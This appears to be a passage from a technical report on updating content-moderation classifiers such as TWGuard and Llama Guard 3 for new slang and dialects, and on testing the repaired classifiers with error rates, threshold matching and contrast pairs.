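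One result suggests that TWGuard learned more than the quirks of its sources. Its F1 on ToxicChat, a separate collection of real chatbot prompts, was 0.645, compared with a published score of 0.538 for Llama Guard 3.

### Keeping up with new slang

Retraining on recent messages changes the classifier itself. The other two repairs add the meanings of new words to its input. An operator can write definitions into the prompt, or a program can search for current meanings whenever a message arrives.

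| Repair | Main delay | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Collecting and labelling examples | Misses slang that appears between two rounds |
| Supplied definitions | Someone has to notice the word | The model treats every use of the word alike |
| Retrieval of meanings | Sources have to record the new meaning | The program doesn't look up familiar words with a new sense |

If a classifier is retrained every six months, a new word will wait three months on average for the next round, plus the time annotators need to label examples. Retraining doesn't have to take much data or hardware, though. Chu and colleagues trained their guard, TWGuard, on a single graphics card. Another version, trained on only 1,078 Taiwanese prompts, caught 97.7% of unsafe prompts and flagged 1.7% of safe ones.

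But their experiment concerns regional usage rather than new usage. The forum collection dates from 2019, five years before Llama Guard 3 came out, so the guard's developers could have trained it on the same slang. Justen and colleagues provide better evidence on updating. On their newspaper comments, F1 was higher when the training data included comments from the test months. Retraining in practice would probably raise F1 less, because developers can't train on comments that readers haven't written yet. The new data should supplement the old, since people keep using older insults.

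Definitions can take effect as soon as someone writes them, but only in a model that follows written instructions. A toxicity scorer such as Perspective can't use them. A definition also has to cover both the harmful and harmless senses of a word and explain how to tell them apart. Otherwise the model may become stricter or more lenient about the word regardless of which sense is meant. ShieldGemma, for example, became more lenient towards slurs in general when its policy allowed reclaimed ones.

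A tester could measure how much a definition helps by repeating Carpenter and colleagues' experiment with Pokémon names on the same tweets, adding a note that the name sometimes means an opioid. If the models then found most of the opioid tweets they had missed, without flagging the unrelated ones, they had lacked only the vocabulary. If they flagged both kinds, they had not been able to use the context to tell them apart.

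Retrieval means the operator does not have to predict which words will matter. It works best for newly coined words, which a program can detect because they are missing from its vocabulary. Existing words used as insults, such as "gammon" or "snowflake", would not trigger a search, so the program would have to look up ordinary words too and choose between their senses. Anyone can edit some online dictionaries, including people who want an insult to look harmless. Mehta and Giunchiglia's results suggest that young users would be a better source for their own slang.

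A fair comparison of the three repairs would use the same new words and cut-off date for each, then count errors on harmful and harmless uses separately. It should also record how long each repair took, because even a perfect definition helps little once people have stopped using the word.

### Testing the repaired classifier

A developer should measure both the false-positive rate and the share of harmful posts missed, before and after the repair. In Halevy and colleagues' experiments, MinDiff, which penalises a classifier for scoring two groups differently, had the lowest false-positive rate on AAE tweets in the Founta data, at 8.2% compared with 18.3% for the specialist. But it missed 53% of the harmful AAE tweets. The large variation between its training runs suggests that it labelled nearly everything harmless in about half of them.

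If a repair lowers one error rate and raises the other, the developer can adjust the repaired classifier's threshold until it flags as many harmless messages as the original did, then compare how many harmful messages each version misses. In the invented example at the start of this section, both versions flag 10 harmless messages at a threshold of 0.8, and the misses fall from 60 to 30.

The developer should run both versions on the same messages to see which verdicts changed. In the invented example, retraining reduces the false positives at a threshold of 0.6 from 30 to 20. Suppose it cleared 15 of the messages the original had wrongly flagged, but wrongly flagged 5 others. If each changed verdict were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If retraining had instead cleared 25 and wrongly flagged 15 others, the total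 would still be 20, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Testing on varieties that were not in the training data shows whether the classifier learned more than a list of acceptable words. A developer who has repaired a classifier for AAE could test it on Jamaican English or Singlish, with native speakers providing the labels. If false positives fall only in AAE, the classifier has probably just learned that certain AAE words are harmless. The repair still helps AAE speakers, but each new variety will need its own. In an unseen language, the developer should also prompt the model to explain some of the messages, since it may fail because it can't interpret them.

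Contrast pairs directly test whether a classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic, provided that neither half of a pair was in the training data. A classifier trained on the harmful half may recognise the topic of the harmless half and appear to distinguish the two. HaloGuard's developers avoid this by keeping everything that descends from one idea in the same part of the data, including both halves of the pair, all translations and any disguised versions. Splitting individual prompts at random would scatter these across the training and test sets.

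People who did not work on the training data should write the test pairs, in the dialect or language the repair was meant to help. For African American English, a pair might consist of a real threat and a joke between friends that uses the same loaded words. The developer should count how often the classifier labels both messages correctly, and get new pairs for the next round.
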